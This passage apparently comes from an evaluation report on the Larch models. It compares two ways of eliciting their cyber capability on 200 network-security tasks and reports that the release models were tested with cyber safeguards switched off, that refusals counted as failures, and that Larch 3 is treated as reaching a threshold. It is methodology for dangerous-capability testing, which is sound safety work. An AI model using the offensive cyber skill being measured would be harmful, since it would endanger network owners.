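| Scaffold | The same ReAct loop for both models, unchanged since Larch 1 | For each model, the best of six scaffolds on 60 development tasks |
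| Reasoning effort | Medium | The better of medium and high on the development tasks |
| Staff time | One day per model | 15 days per model |
| Token budget | 8 million per task | 8 million per task |

*Test.* Both models made one attempt at each of 200 network-security tasks, which the evaluators had not used for tuning. The evaluators tested the release version of each model with its cyber safeguards switched off. Larch 3 refused two tasks under each method, and the refusals count as failures.

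Doubling the token budget raised Larch 3's tuned score by one point. With five attempts per task, the model solved 74% of the tasks at least once. The evaluators will publish both models' development scores for all 12 combinations of scaffold and reasoning effort.

The evaluators treat Larch 3 as having reached the threshold, and they can't rule out that more work would raise its score. The tuned scaffold still has one known fault. It can't display images, which may have affected five tasks.
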